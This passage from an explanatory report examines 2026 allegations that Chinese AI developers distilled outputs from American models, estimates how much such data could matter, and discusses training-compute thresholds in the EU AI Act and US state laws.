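Anthropic says it identified all three with high confidence, but the underlying records aren't public. It also says it noticed MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that time, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

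OpenAI made a similar accusation in the same month. It told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, which gives no figures. In the summer, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, The Decoder reports.

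The main reply to Anthropic's allegations is that distillation is normal practice. Fortune's (2026) coverage raised the question of where standard practice begins. American researchers have trained on stronger models' outputs for years, and NDTV Profit cites Stanford's Alpaca and Microsoft's Orca as examples. Anthropic agrees that the method is legitimate but objects to competitors using it without permission and in breach of its terms.

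Another reply is that Chinese developers are good at building models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls this the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results and points out that the company has worked on its GLM series since 2021. Z.ai made the leading open model of June 2026, yet it isn't one of the three developers named in Anthropic's statement. Its absence doesn't prove that it never used such data, but a short delay is not by itself evidence that a developer copied anyone.

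### How much the copied data contributed

Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its statement includes no experiment to support this. The best test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the disputed data and one without. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it competes with these developers and argues that the episode strengthens the case for export controls on chips.

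The alleged quantities are small for pretraining but could matter a lot in post-training. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess, MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would total 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion used to pretrain Qwen3. But 13 million exchanges is 16 times the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used to turn six ordinary models into strong reasoners. The 150,000 exchanges that DeepSeek allegedly collected are less than a fifth of those 800,000 samples.

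The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to their value. An exchange in which Claude grades an answer may help reinforcement learning without adding any text to the training data. A full solution with its reasoning is worth more than an answer alone.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results are a sign of distillation. Anthropic's software blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a model trained largely on Claude's answers would be trained on few such examples. It might match Claude on general tests but do badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did.

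This is possible, but other explanations fit just as well. GLM-5.2 did even worse on ExploitBench, though Kratsios accused only Moonshot. Moonshot may not have trained its model much on finding security flaws, or such long and difficult tasks may need a more generally capable model. The timing also limits how much Fable could have contributed. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 by late July. Fable's answers could have helped with the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have learned how to build most of the model before then.

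Distillation without permission probably shortened the delay for some models, especially in coding and agent tasks, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much. Distillation couldn't explain all of the catching up, since open-model developers still had to pretrain models strong enough to learn from another model's answers.

### Rules that depend on training compute

Small capable models cause a problem for laws that identify powerful models by their training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents.

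Most models that fit on a consumer card are well below that threshold. By the 6ND rule, a dense model with 40 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens takes 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-1.7B took less than 1/25 of the threshold. Many large open models are below it as well, because they use only a few of their parameters for each token. These are Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its scores on the Capabilities Index:

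| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 142.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4, but only GPT-4 exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU automatically presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach justify it, but it must decide on each model separately.

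The act partly accounts for distillation, because under Recital 111 training compute includes generating synthetic data as well as pretraining and fine-tuning. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens for a 27-billion-parameter student that trains on 36 trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the data takes 2.0 × 10²⁴, for a total of 7.8 × 10²⁴, which is still below the threshold.

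The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher in this example also trained on 36 trillion tokens, its training took 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting that compute would put the student far above the threshold, but it would also make a weak student look as powerful as a strong one with the same teacher. And a developer that buys the data from a company that doesn't publish its model's size can't even calculate the compute used to generate it.

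New York's legislature tried to address distillation directly in its RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. The version it passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. A project as cheap as VibeThinker-1.5B would have fallen below the $5 million threshold.

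The legislature later amended the act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, which defines frontier models by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and has no separate clause for distillation. The final law may therefore differ from the 2025 clause.

Sara Hooker, who also argues that scaling is losing its importance, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Better data, distillation and longer answers can all make a model more capable without much more training compute. If governments do use thresholds, she recommends that they adjust them over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

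In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but defend it as a first filter. Developers can estimate it before training begins, which they can't do with capabilities. It is also fairly cheap to measure, and a compute threshold spares small developers who can't afford to train a frontier model. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should then test the model itself to decide which precautions it needs.

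The measured delays support Heim and Koessler's case for catching a new capability when it first appears, because the first model to have it usually comes from a developer with a very large budget. They also support Hooker's objection, because within a year or so a model below the threshold may well have much the same capability, and anyone may be able to download it. A rule that has to cover these later models needs to be based on tests of what they can do.

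Lowering the threshold each year wouldn't solve this for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP after two years to keep covering the same capabilities. The lower threshold would also cover Qwen3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.
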